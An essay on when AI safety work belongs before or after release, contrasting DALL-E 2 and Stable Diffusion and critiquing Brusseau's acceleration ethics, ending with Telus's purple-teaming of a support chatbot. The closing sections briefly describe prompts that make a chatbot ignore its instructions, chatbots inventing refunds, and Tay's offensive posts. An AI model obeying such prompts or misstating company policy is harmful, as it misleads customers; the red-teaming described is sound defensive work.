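# Safety before or after release: the acceleration-ethics argument about AI and its critics

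## Two places to put safety in the life of an AI system

A company that builds an AI system has to decide when to release it and how much it needs to know about the dangers first. On one view, most of the safety work comes before release, and the public gets the system only after the company has shown that it is safe. On the other, most of the work comes after release, because nobody really learns what a system does until many people use it, and because its builders can fix faults as they appear. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have faced versions of this problem for decades. In AI, it became a public dispute in 2022, over two programs that generate images from written descriptions.

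OpenAI began previewing one of them, DALL-E 2, in April 2022, to no more than 400 people. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* lists 200 employees, 165 "company friends" (board members, a few people from Microsoft, and employees' friends and relatives), ten creatives and a few researchers. OpenAI kept the number low so that people could review the images and study possible misuse. By 18 May users had made over 3 million images. Jang (2022), in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly had been flagged, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as breaches of the rules. Confirmed breaches were therefore fewer than two in ten thousand of those images, though this counts only what OpenAI caught. The company then let in up to 1,000 people a week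 from a waiting list, opened a paid trial version over the summer, and dropped the waiting list in September. By then, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 1.5 million people were making 2 million images a day.

Stability AI, a smaller company, instead published the weights of its model Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine what it produces. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, summed up the difference from DALL-E 2 as "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a good enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* announced a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a filter for unwanted images that was on by default but adjustable by users.

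In September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House science office about what she called the unsafe release of Stable Diffusion. Her letter, reproduced in the archive Vote Smart, contrasts the model with DALL-E 2, which blocked many of the violent and pornographic pictures that people were already making with Stable Diffusion. She asked the government to use any power it had over such releases, including export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. She praised Stability AI's aim of giving more people access to AI but objected to how it had released the model. Within three weeks the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied with *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety*, by the philosopher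 James Brusseau, treats the launches of the two models as examples of rival ethics and sides with the view that those who want to stop a release should have to justify stopping it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a step that had sounded far-fetched in 2022. Four members of Congress, from both parties, promptly asked the department to state its legal authority and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

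### From training to everyday use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. They train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on a very large number of specialised chips. They then refine the model for its purpose, repeatedly adjusting and testing it until the results meet their specification. Next, they combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful requests, to form what the report calls a system. Finally, they deploy the system, then monitor it and update it to fix problems found in real use.

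A company can deploy a system without releasing it. *Internal use* means running a system inside the organisation that built it, whether or not anyone else ever gets it. *Release* means making it available to people outside that organisation. By these definitions, the 200 OpenAI employees who tried DALL-E 2 were internal users, and OpenAI released it to the other 200 or so people.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the ways outsiders can get access to an AI system from fully closed to fully open. The company may admit a small group of testers. It may run the system on its own servers and let the public use it through a web page, or let other companies' software send requests through an application programming interface (API). In each case, every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can watch for abuse, block a user or change the model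 quickly. Researchers call a deliberate arrangement of this kind structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes its purpose as letting the developer enforce rules of use, monitor use and revoke access.

With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters for download and cannot withdraw or change the copies afterward. Solaiman points out that downloading a model lets outside researchers examine it far more thoroughly than they could by only sending it questions, but also lets other people switch off its filters. Full openness also includes the training data and the code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) therefore calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy.

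*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes between whether a system has been released and how many people can use it, because a system may be available to someone who lacks the hardware or skill to run it. The difference mattered a good deal in 2022. Only a few laboratories could have used weights that needed a data centre, but Stable Diffusion was small enough to run on fairly cheap home equipment, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted at the time.

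### Release gates and continuing safety

A *release gate* is a condition that a system must meet before its developer may release it. Either the developer or a government can set the condition. *Continuing safety* is the work of monitoring, testing and correcting a system for as long as it is in use.

For example, OpenAI had to deal with an image generator that produced pictures of much the same sort of person whenever a user typed "firefighter" without mentioning race or sex.

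With a release gate, testers would look for this fault before anyone outside the company had the program. They might list a hundred occupations, generate several hundred pictures of each, count who appears in them, and compare the counts with a limit fixed in advance. If the program failed, the company would hold it back while engineers worked on it, and the testers would then repeat the test. Users would never see the fault, but everyone would have to wait for the repair, including people who only wanted pictures of boats. The gate would also miss any fault the testers had not thought to test for.

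With continuing safety, the company would release the program, monitor its output, and repair it in service. OpenAI did roughly this with DALL-E 2, on a small scale. It asked early users to flag problem images, then added a technique that takes effect when a prompt describes a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI describes the change in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds, though the final rate could still be low if the starting rate was very low, and the multiple alone doesn't give that rate. OpenAI made the correction in the system around the model, on its own servers, so it could apply it for every user at once. If the correction had spoiled other pictures, OpenAI could have used a *rollback*, which means replacing a released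 version with an earlier one.

With this second method, any harm falls on the people who encounter a fault before it is repaired. When the fault is a run of similar-looking firefighters, the harm to any one user is fairly small, and it is easy to see why a company would accept it. It would be much harder to accept the harm from a filter that let through sexual images of children. Much of the argument between the two camps is about which of these cases a new system resembles, and people usually have to guess before release.

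A developer can do both by putting a program through the occupations test before release, watching it afterward, and running the same test on every update. The disagreement is about how much of each to do, and about what a developer may do while still unsure whether the program is safe.

### Four positions on a scale

The positions people take, or could take, run from all the weight before release to nearly all of it after.

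| Position | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only | The system must pass a release gate | Nobody has a duty to look again |
| Approval plus monitoring | The system must pass a release gate | The developer must watch for faults, report them and correct them |
| Staged release | The system must pass a check before each widening of access | Experience at each stage feeds the next check |
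| Release first, correct later | The developer goes ahead unless someone gives a good reason to stop | Developer, users and outsiders find faults and repair them |

*Staged release*, the third of these, means widening access step by step, with a check at each step. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied the effects in between. With DALL-E 2 it gave access to more people in stages. An engineer quoted in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes releasing research papers first, then an API, then the weights. OpenAI uses the term *iterative deployment* for releasing a series of systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The stages need to be long enough to learn something, and Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.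 The limits on access also need to hold. She records that Stable Diffusion began as a staged release, but its weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first let people use a version on its servers.

Hardly anyone defends approval alone, and even those who argue hardest for rules before release tend to want monitoring as well. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, cite thalidomide, the drug that left over 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities and led the United States to require rigorous trials before a medicine goes on sale. They also cite aviation, where the chance of a fatal crash fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million. Yet for AI they recommend the European Union's AI Act, partly because of its regulatory sandboxes, in which developers try out systems under official supervision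 before putting them on the market. The aviation figures are also little help in choosing between the two methods, because airlines and regulators use both, certifying aircraft before they fly and learning from what goes wrong afterwards.

Hardly anyone leaves all safety work until after release, either. Eshoo overstated her case when she wrote that Stability AI "took no discernable steps" against misuse before release. The company had given the model to researchers first, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day. It had also built the filter, which Eshoo's letter mentions but dismisses as easy to get round. She was right about that, and it is the more serious charge. Even Brusseau, who supplies the theory for releasing first, accepts that there can be good enough reasons to halt a system.

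Most large developers now take a position between the two. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them as adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. A company's exact position may depend as much on its rivals as on its principles. OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list the month after Stable Diffusion came out. It credited better filters, which may fully explain the decision, but Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* describes Stable Diffusion as having drawn attention away from DALL-E by offering a similar service with many fewer limits.

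### The Collingridge dilemma

Both camps draw on an argument that the British scholar David Collingridge made in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To steer a technology away from harm, people need to know what harm it will do and to be able to change it. Collingridge observed that they can seldom do both at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to say what to change. Later the effects are plain, but businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers cut emissions.

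People who favour a release gate take this as a reason to act early. If a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads, it should be controlled before it spreads, even on imperfect evidence. Eguiluz and colleagues make this argument and add that AI worsens the problem because companies keep deploying it in critical services, where people may recognise the damage only after it is serious. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites a similar observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only once it was in wide use.

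But that last observation supports the other camp equally well. If the risks appear only in wide use, a safety check before wide use will test for the wrong things, and a regulator who acts early will act in ignorance. Collingridge himself wrote that at the early stage not enough can be known about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development". On this reading, people can learn about the harms only through release, so it is sensible to get that knowledge sooner.

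*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma, which match the two camps quite closely: predict a technology's effects as early as possible, or keep the rules flexible enough to change as people learn. How well either works seems to vary with the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that reviews over forty years of experience, finds the dilemma real but far from absolute. Societies have coped well when a new product caused harm in a familiar way, such as smoke from a chimney, because people could understand the danger before the product spread. They have coped badly with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is a fair description of general-purpose AI. The article adds that allowing cars onto the road first and making them cleaner later counts as a success only if nature is resilient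 enough not to collapse in the meantime.

Collingridge's advice was to prefer technologies that people can still correct after a mistake, and to keep looking for mistakes. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect most of his remedies. His advice favours OpenAI in one respect, because in 2022 the company could still change DALL-E 2 for all of its million and a half users, while Stability AI had given up that power over every downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion. But defenders of open weights can also cite Collingridge, because he wanted societies to keep their options open and thought many small units left more room for manoeuvre than a few large ones.

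## The acceleration-ethics argument, premise by premise

Brusseau, who teaches philosophy at Pace University in New York, treats ignorance about a new technology as a reason to go ahead, whereas Collingridge treated it as a difficulty that people have to manage. Brusseau's position, *acceleration ethics*, is that further innovation is the best answer to the risks that innovation creates. He contrasts it with *precaution*, the position that uncertainty about serious harm is a reason to hold back. In *From the history of philosophy to the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a guide to his own work, he says that technological advance should not wait for a guarantee of safety.

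He has stated the position several times since 2022, and it contains two arguments. The first is about how to keep an AI tool safe, and most of his opponents could accept it. The second, about who must make a case when a developer wants to release something, is considerably weaker. Both draw on the same list of premises, so a reader can easily take the good argument as support for the weak one.

### The five elements

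Brusseau posted his paper on the two image generators on 4 December 2022, a little over three months after Stable Diffusion came out. Brusseau (2025) restated the theory in *A Case Study in Acceleration AI Ethics*, a preprint about a generative AI language tool that the Canadian telecommunications company Telus had developed. The journal *Law, Ethics & Technology* published the paper in 2026. Both versions of the theory have five elements, but the order and some of the wording differ.

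| Element | In 2022 | In the Telus paper | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Third: "The only way out is through: more, faster" | First: "innovation solves innovation problems" | When AI causes harm, the answer is more AI |
| Value of innovation | Second: "Innovation is intrinsically valuable" | Second, in the same words | A breakthrough is worth having before anyone asks what it will do |
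| Value of the unknown | First: "Uncertainty is encouraging" | Third: "the unknown is encouraging" | Not knowing what will happen is itself a reason to proceed |
| Governance | Fourth: "Decentralization" | Fourth: "governance is decentralized" | Rules come from the people who use a tool, after they start using it |
| Embedding | Fifth: "Embedding" | Fifth: "ethics is embedded" | Ethicists work with the engineers instead of issuing restrictions from outside |

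The repair element moved to the top. In 2022 Brusseau illustrated it with deepfake pornography, which people could make with Stable Diffusion. A cautious company would limit access while it studied the problem. He praised Stability AI for leaving the model available while a $200,000 prize was offered for the best open-source deepfake detector. He also praised MIT students who had found a way to alter a photograph's pixels so that image generators could not easily manipulate it. Brusseau (2025), in *How Ethics Diverges between American and European AI*, gives a medical example, noting that AI needs a great deal of personal information to read medical images well, which puts patients' privacy at risk. Engineers can respond by adding noise to the data, or by making a trained model "unlearn" what it took from a particular person. He concedes that whether a given repair works is a factual question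 that ethics cannot answer.

The new order is an improvement. The 2022 paper presents ignorance as attractive before explaining what anyone would do about a harm. In the Telus paper, Brusseau puts repair first, drops the word "faster" from the label, and presents the whole approach as a way of "maximizing social responsibility through innovation". His comparison of American and European AI lists only four elements, leaving out embedding. In a 2026 interview, *When Freedom and Authenticity Diverge*, he defines acceleration by its claim about repair and names only two "core beliefs" beneath it, the value of innovation and the value of the unknown. These are the two elements that his account of safety does not need.

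### Two arguments from one list

Brusseau does not set his elements out as premises and a conclusion. Here is a reconstruction of what they imply about safety:

1. Some of the harms of a new AI tool come to light only when people use it.
2. Developers and outsiders can repair such harms with further technical work while the tool is in use.
3. People work out what a tool may and may not do by using it, so its rules go on changing after release.
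4. Ethicists who work beside the engineers can turn what users discover into changes to the tool.
5. Therefore the mechanisms that keep a tool safe are continuing features of the working tool, and no test before release can take their place.

The opening premise restates Brusseau's element about the unknown but leaves out the encouragement. It concerns what people can know, so a cautious regulator could hold it as firmly as an enthusiast. The argument then depends mostly on the claims that a tool can be repaired in service and that rules arise from use. If nobody could repair a tool in service, continuing safety would only mean watching the damage. If the rules were complete on the day of release, the developer would only have to check that the tool kept obeying them. Embedding makes the work quicker, but an outside auditor with good access could do much of it.

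This argument does not depend on innovation having value in itself. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019), a paper on models that other people adapt to new purposes, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It starts from the poor record of formal risk assessment in predicting the most profound effects of new technology. It argues that setting rules in advance against foreseeable misuse may be prudent but is incomplete, because users apply models in ways that the producer neither planned nor controls. Governance should therefore rely on feedback. But *Pretrained AI Models* also favours broad public deliberation over letting innovators govern themselves, a preference accelerationists are unlikely to share.

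The conclusion about safety is compatible with a release gate, too. To get from "safety work must continue after release" to "release should not wait", Brusseau has to add something, and he adds his two claims about value:

1. Innovation is valuable in itself, whatever follows from it.
2. The unknown is desirable in itself.
3. Whatever is valuable in itself may go ahead until someone gives a stronger reason against it.
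4. Therefore anyone who wants to stop a release must justify stopping it.

This claim is about who bears the *burden of proof*, the duty to give evidence or let the other side's position stand. Brusseau calls it the burden of restriction. Under what he calls conventional ethics, designers must show why nobody should restrict their project. Under acceleration, "the default setting is develop and deploy", and objectors must make their case. In his examples, OpenAI accepted the burden with its long sign-up process, and Stability AI refused it with a web page that did not even ask for an email address.

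### Sumo wrestlers and rules that arise from use

The premise about rules is the least familiar, and Brusseau explains it with an example from the founder of Stability AI. In a *New York Times* interview in October 2022, the founder complained that centralised companies assign a gender at random whenever a word doesn't specify one, so a user who types "sumo wrestler" gets women. The description fits OpenAI's fix for generating firefighters who looked alike.

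In Brusseau's alternative, a user who types "sumo" and dislikes the picture tries again with "male sumo" or "female sumo". Many other users do the same. Their pictures spread and enter the data that developers use to train the next version of the model, which changes what "sumo" alone produces without any committee deciding that it should. As Brusseau puts it, "the produced graphics are the guidelines for future production". He hopes that each user will eventually type "sumo" and get what they had in mind. He admits that the process can go wrong. Some image generators have produced a black swan when asked for a "swan", presumably because black swans are over-represented in captioned pictures on the internet.

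The process is less decentralised than it sounds, because a small group decides what to do with the material users supply. A copy of Stable Diffusion on a home computer doesn't change as its owner uses it. Before users' pictures can affect later ones, a developer has to collect them, decide which to keep, and train a new model. Brusseau also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The developer usually chooses those people and writes their instructions.

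It is also doubtful that the result is a rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), distinguished a rule from a habit by how people react when someone departs from it. If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturdays, a neighbour who stays at home has done nothing wrong. If the custom is for men to take off their hats in church, others will criticise a man who keeps his on, and they will think the criticism fair. By that test, Brusseau's users have only habits, which give the model a default but not a rule. Those who type "male sumo" don't think that people who type "female sumo" are doing wrong.

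A default is adequate for sumo wrestlers, and arguably better than OpenAI's coin toss, but it is useless where a society needs a prohibition. Suppose thousands of people ask for fake nude pictures of a singer and refine their prompts until they are satisfied. The same process would make the next model better at producing such pictures. The singer has no say because she isn't one of the users. Eguiluz and colleagues give real examples, including AI-generated explicit images of Taylor Swift.

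Brusseau's more recent example is stronger. On the social network X, contributors to the Community Notes feature can propose a correction to a misleading post, and others vote on whether it helps. X attaches the note if people with diverse views agree that it does. Contributors are judging one another's conduct by a standard, so this example does better on Hart's test. But X wrote the voting procedure before anybody voted, and can change or abolish it. Users are applying a rule that a company made, which is a sensible division of labour but falls well short of government by users.

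Brusseau distinguishes two ideas in his premise: that rules come after release rather than before, and that they come from the many rather than the few. Only the first holds in the sumo case, where a few people at OpenAI made the rule about gender in response to use. The argument for continuing safety requires only that somebody can revise the rules after release, so it does not depend on Brusseau's view of who should revise them.

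Embedding has a similar weakness. Brusseau wants ethicists to work "closer to translation than to restriction", and thinks it matters more that they formulate dilemmas than that they resolve them. That leaves out one of the more useful things an insider can do, which is to keep AI out of a feature where it doesn't belong. In interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), several people who promote ethics inside technology companies described a problem where the right answer was to leave AI out altogether, since no correction to the model would have helped. An ethicist who may translate but not restrict could notice such a case but couldn't act on it.

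### Is a tool like a painting?

Brusseau supports the claim that innovation is valuable in itself by comparing it with art. If criminals commission a painting and use it to launder money, the crime doesn't make it a worse painting. He thinks the creative achievement in AI is likewise separate from its later use. He applies this even to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that wipes out humanity while following an instruction to make paperclips. The value of the innovation, he writes, "subsists, even while its effects in the world are condemned".

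Money laundering is a convenient example for his argument because launderers don't need the painting to be good. They need an object with a high and debatable price, and a bad painting would do if a dealer vouched for it. Stable Diffusion's achievement was that it could make a convincing picture of almost anything somebody described, and that same ability let people use it for fake pornography. A closer comparison from art would be *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's 1935 film of a Nazi party rally, which was effective propaganda because it was skillfully made. Critics have argued for decades about whether its purpose spoils it as art, but few of them think its camera work settles whether anyone should have shown it in 1935.

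I think a tool can often keep its creative worth despite being misused, in the sense that engineers admire a clever mechanism built for a bad end. But admiring a tool is different from letting it circulate freely.

In the art market, for example, European Union law has required dealers since 2020 to check who their customer is before a sale of €10,000 or more, and nobody regards the check as a criticism of the painting.

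Brusseau's own wording creates a further difficulty for the comparison. He says that art and AI are both worthwhile "even before the finished work is publicly revealed". If so, a model already has its creative value while it sits on the developer's servers, and a release gate would take none of that value away. The premise supports at most the freedom to build, but the dispute with Eshoo was about the decision to publish. Brusseau could reply that an invention becomes an innovation only when people take it up, which is close to how economists use the word "innovation". But then its value would depend partly on what happens in society, which he has denied.

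### The traveller with a one-way ticket

To illustrate his view of the unknown, Brusseau describes people who buy a one-way ticket to a place they know nothing about. In the interview he names Jack Kerouac and Isabelle Eberhardt, a Swiss writer who wandered through North Africa around 1900. He says they went because of, rather than despite, not knowing what they would find. Nor is this a gamble on good results. He mentions that people soon adapted image generation to robot navigation and protein design, but he calls such outcomes reassuring and "no more than that".

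The feeling, which many people will recognise, is an incomplete justification for release because Eberhardt risked mainly herself. She died in a flash flood in Algeria at 27. A developer who releases an image generator for the thrill of finding out what happens puts other people at risk, including some who never use the program. Eguiluz and colleagues list a case from Almendralejo, in Spain, in which the victims of AI-generated sexual images were minors.

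In medicine, safety testing has long come before release. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, note that even at the most desperate point of the Covid-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards or at the same time. They are writing about machines that can injure people, so the comparison is fair for a robot but somewhat too strong for a program that draws boats. It still shows that curiosity, and even urgent need, are not always enough to justify exposing the public to an untested risk.

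The theory's argument about safety also conflicts with its argument about release. Brusseau complains that precaution is "greedy for the kind of knowledge that is constricting", but continuing safety requires a great deal of that knowledge. A developer who monitors a tool, logs its faults and tests each update is steadily replacing the unknown with the known. If the unknown is good in itself, every one of those tests removes something good. A more sensible version of his premise is that uncertainty is welcome when people can keep the good surprises and stop the bad ones, but the argument then depends entirely on whether they can in fact stop the bad ones.

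Some effects were foreseeable in 2022. Stability AI had built a filter for unwanted images before release, so it evidently expected people to make some. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar discusses the complaint that ethicists who try to think ahead focus on the worst possible outcomes, and so offer no guidance for the likelier futures in which AI avoids catastrophe but still changes society irreversibly. That complaint is about which futures ethicists consider, so it is compatible with a developer foreseeing ordinary misuse and preparing for it, while admitting that other effects will come as a surprise.

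### What would be reason enough to stop?

Brusseau's reply to the charge of recklessness, written in 2022, is that valuing innovation for itself "does not make AI unstoppable". He said those who want to halt a system need ethical reasons that outweigh the creative reason for making it. In 2025 he wrote more strongly that innovation is "always justified" at the outset, and that the remaining question is whether more powerful arguments count against continuing.

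He never says how powerful, but his examples give some idea. He names deepfake pornography and crude racism from language models as problems that acceleration responds to by continuing. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after it began posting offensive remarks, and Brusseau presents this as an extreme case of hesitation. Apparently, none of these problems is reason enough to halt. He condemns the effects of the paperclip machine, which ends humanity, so presumably its engineers should have stopped. Nearly every real decision about a release falls between these extremes.

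The gap matters because it affects which releases go ahead. Let *B* be the benefit that people expect from a release, *H* the harm they expect, and *C* the creative value of the innovation, all on one scale. Somebody who cares only about consequences would stop the release when *H* is greater than *B*, while Brusseau would stop it when *H* is greater than *B* + *C*. The two will nearly always agree if *C* is small, but if *C* is large, Brusseau would allow some releases that everyone expects to do more harm than good, and people would be harmed for the sake of the engineers' creativity. Brusseau gives no way to estimate *C*, and he could hardly base an estimate on a tool's effects, since he claims that *C* doesn't depend on them.

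Brusseau's philosophical labels obscure this choice. He calls the American attitude deontological and the European one consequentialist. Deontological ethics holds that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results, while consequentialist ethics judges acts by their results. But a consequentialist can count creative work as a good result, alongside health or pleasure. And once Brusseau allows that reasons for halting can outweigh innovation's value, he is weighing goods against harms like everyone else, with no special priority for innovation.

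Uncertainty weakens the objector's position in two ways. Nobody knows *H* very well at release, so if the burden of proof lies with the objector, that ignorance counts in favour of going ahead. Brusseau then counts it again by treating the unknown as attractive in itself. An objector must therefore produce evidence that hardly anyone could have before release, and must also outweigh the value Brusseau places on the unknown, which grows as evidence becomes scarcer.

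The interviewer in *When Freedom and Authenticity Diverge* asked Brusseau where the argument reaches its limits, where the speed limit should be, and who should set it. Brusseau restated the case for acceleration, then said that the debate depends on the value of innovation and the value of the unknown, and that "everyone will have their own unique answers". He named no limit and nobody to set one. His answer might work for travellers, who can each decide whether to buy a ticket, but it doesn't help with releasing an AI system, because one decision exposes people who have answered the question differently.

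Brusseau had come closer to the subject before. The AI Summit New York's *How to Set the AI Innovation Speed Limit* (2024) is the abstract of a talk that he lists as his own in *Academic Biography*. It says the talk will help people develop a framework "within their own organizations", which suggests that each company sets its own limit. It also says that moving too quickly "can lead to errors and liability". That is good practical advice, and it concerns consequences. To his credit, Brusseau also wrote in 2025 that there is no reason to expect one answer to cover every application of AI. If so, the burden of proof might reasonably lie with the objector for a drawing program and with the developer for a system that diagnoses cancer. But that difference would have to come from their likely effects, since both are innovations.

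### Does harmful novelty count as innovation?

Some critics would object much earlier in the argument. Eguiluz and colleagues treat innovation as "inherently synonymous with responsible innovation". They take the idea of responsible innovation from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which describes it as trustworthy, responsive to social needs and accountable to society. By this definition, a system that discriminates against poor people who apply for credit isn't innovation, even if it is new and profitable.

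The reply is neat but settles very little. Brusseau reaches his conclusion by treating novelty as valuable in itself, while Eguiluz and colleagues make accountability part of the meaning of "innovation." If they are right about the word, Brusseau can still agree that innovation is always valuable, but he can't say on the day of release whether a given system is an innovation. Even with their definition, the developer must still decide whether to publish a new program without knowing what it will do.

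Eguiluz and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue from cases. They point out that biased or unaccountable systems have already done damage, so the objectors whom Brusseau asks for evidence often have some. They also dispute his account of where repairs come from. In the interview, he credits innovation with producing differential privacy and federated learning, two techniques for learning from data while protecting the individuals in it. Eguiluz and colleagues credit Europe's data protection regulation with spurring both. Researchers had introduced the techniques before the regulation took effect in 2018, so the regulation probably helped spread and refine them.

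Other legal scholars doubt that the American and European approaches differ as neatly as either side supposes. In *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) compare the two in data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They conclude that the European system is not meaningfully based on rights, but not that the American model is better. Herbosch (2026) examines the EU's AI Act and a recurring American proposal to suspend state regulation of AI, and finds both too crude to protect either innovation or safety. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year version of the American proposal in May 2025. If these scholars are right, Brusseau has described two philosophical temperaments fairly well, but he can't infer from the faults of European law that acceleration is the alternative.

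### Permissionless innovation and effective accelerationism

Brusseau's position is easy to confuse with *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a loose online movement that took its name in 2022. Its founders describe technological growth as something close to a law of physics and say people should help it along. *Accelerate or Stall*, a blog post on the movement, reports the criticism that it treats technology alone as the solution to social problems and ignores governance. Brusseau shares some of that confidence in technology, but he doesn't hold that progress is inevitable, he allows for halting it, and two of his five elements are about how to govern AI and where ethicists should work. He also preceded the movement, lecturing on "AI Ethics Decentralized and Accelerated" at a UNESCO conference in September 2021.

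*Permissionless innovation* is a closer relative. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer uses the term for the principle that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Thierer puts the burden of proof where Brusseau does, but for different reasons, which rest on what societies learn by trial and error. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published on Technology Liberation Front, a blog to which he contributes, also argues that companies learn from their mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs, and that early restrictions interrupt this process. The post cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for ruining this learning curve in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. A Lawfare article argues similarly that hasty laws on AI companions cut the learning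 short, and that the laws' mistakes last longer than the technology they were meant for. It recommends that lawmakers limit how long such rules run.

So a person can put the burden of proof on the objector without believing that innovation has any value in itself. Thierer's version is also easier to test. If releasing a certain kind of system taught people little and hurt many of them, his argument would lose its force for that kind of system. The same evidence would not affect Brusseau's value premises, because he holds that an innovation keeps its worth whatever its consequences.

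## Does further innovation repair the harms of innovation?

Brusseau holds that further innovation is the best remedy when an innovation causes harm. This is the easiest claim in acceleration ethics to check, and engineers have now had several years to try it. They have done well at repairing ordinary software, and AI has recently become very good at finding and fixing faults. They have done badly against faked pictures and video, the problem Brusseau first had in mind. His main example, a customer-service chatbot, also seems to have gone well, though largely because of work the company did before any customer could use it.

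### The Telus support agent

Telus, which sells phone and internet service across Canada, added a chatbot to its website in spring 2024. A customer types a question in ordinary words, the program searches more than 1,000 support articles, and a large language model writes an answer. The chatbot had already answered more than 50,000 queries when Telus (2024) announced it on 6 May. Customers with questions about their own accounts can go to a human.

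A chatbot like this may invent an answer, such as promising a refund that the company doesn't offer, and word it as confidently as a true one. Tying the model to a fixed set of articles makes this rarer, but researchers at Telus Digital, the subsidiary that supplied the software around the model, assume that nobody can prevent it entirely. A user may also write a prompt that gets the model to ignore its instructions. Customers also tend to type in private details that the company then has to protect, such as the divorce that explains why two people need to split a phone plan.

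The case is useful to Brusseau because of how Telus responded to these risks. Engineers built a second AI agent that sends the chatbot prompts meant to make it misbehave and flags the risky replies for people to review. Using one AI tool to catch another's mistakes is close to what he recommends in his theory.

In October 2025, Telus Digital launched Fuel iX Fortify, which runs thousands of attacks on a chatbot in minutes and probably derives from the agent in Brusseau's paper. According to Web Summit's *Data done right*, an AI-written summary of a talk by Telus's chief data and trust officer, Pamela Snively, Fortify grew out of tests in which Telus staff attacked the company's systems. Those tests matter more to the argument than the second agent does, because their results determined whether customers would get the chatbot at all.

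### What Telus did before launch

In OneTrust's podcast episode *Why Everyone Should Help Break Your AI* (2026), Snively describes the dispute inside the company. In 2023 the developers wanted to launch the bot. They had built it from the ground up and tested it, and they told her she would find nothing. Others, many of them on her own team, thought generative AI was too unreliable to put in front of customers.

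She invited all of the company's more than 70,000 employees to try to break it. Telus calls the method purple teaming. It combines *red-teaming*, or attacking a system to find its faults, with the work of a "blue team" that repairs them. Fuel iX's *How to Bake Responsible AI Into Generative AI Deployments* (2024) mentions that the method won an award from the Responsible AI Institute in 2023, so Telus had it before the launch.

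Telus's *Building responsible AI together* (2025) describes how such a session runs. Participants first get some training in how AI works and fails. Then one might try regional slang on the chatbot, another might ask it an off-topic question, and a third might play a distressed customer. Privacy experts and developers also attend, so they can start fixing a fault as soon as someone finds it. Telus deliberately recruits non-technical staff, partly because its research found that people who have experienced bias are more alert to whether an AI system treats users fairly.

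The staff found far more faults than Snively had expected. Employees had already been using the bot for some time without finding them because, she told OneTrust, nobody had been trying to break it. She says the company dealt with all of them before launch. The repairs made the bot slower and clunkier, and her team spent the following months refining the guardrails. She had earlier described the same trial and error in TM Forum's *TELUS Chief Data & Trust Officer on her team's mission*, saying that Telus may start with guardrails so strong that a tool loses much of its usefulness, then work out a better balance.

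Telus's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary reporting scheme, gives more detail on how purple teaming works where the company uses it. Testers define how the system should behave, list ways people might misuse it, write test cases and run them in an environment closed to the public. Developers fix the problems the testers find, and the testers try again until the results are satisfactory. Before the system goes into use, the team receives a report on any remaining risks. Telus Digital's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a blunter rule, a release gate under which systems "must pass acceptance criteria before moving to production".

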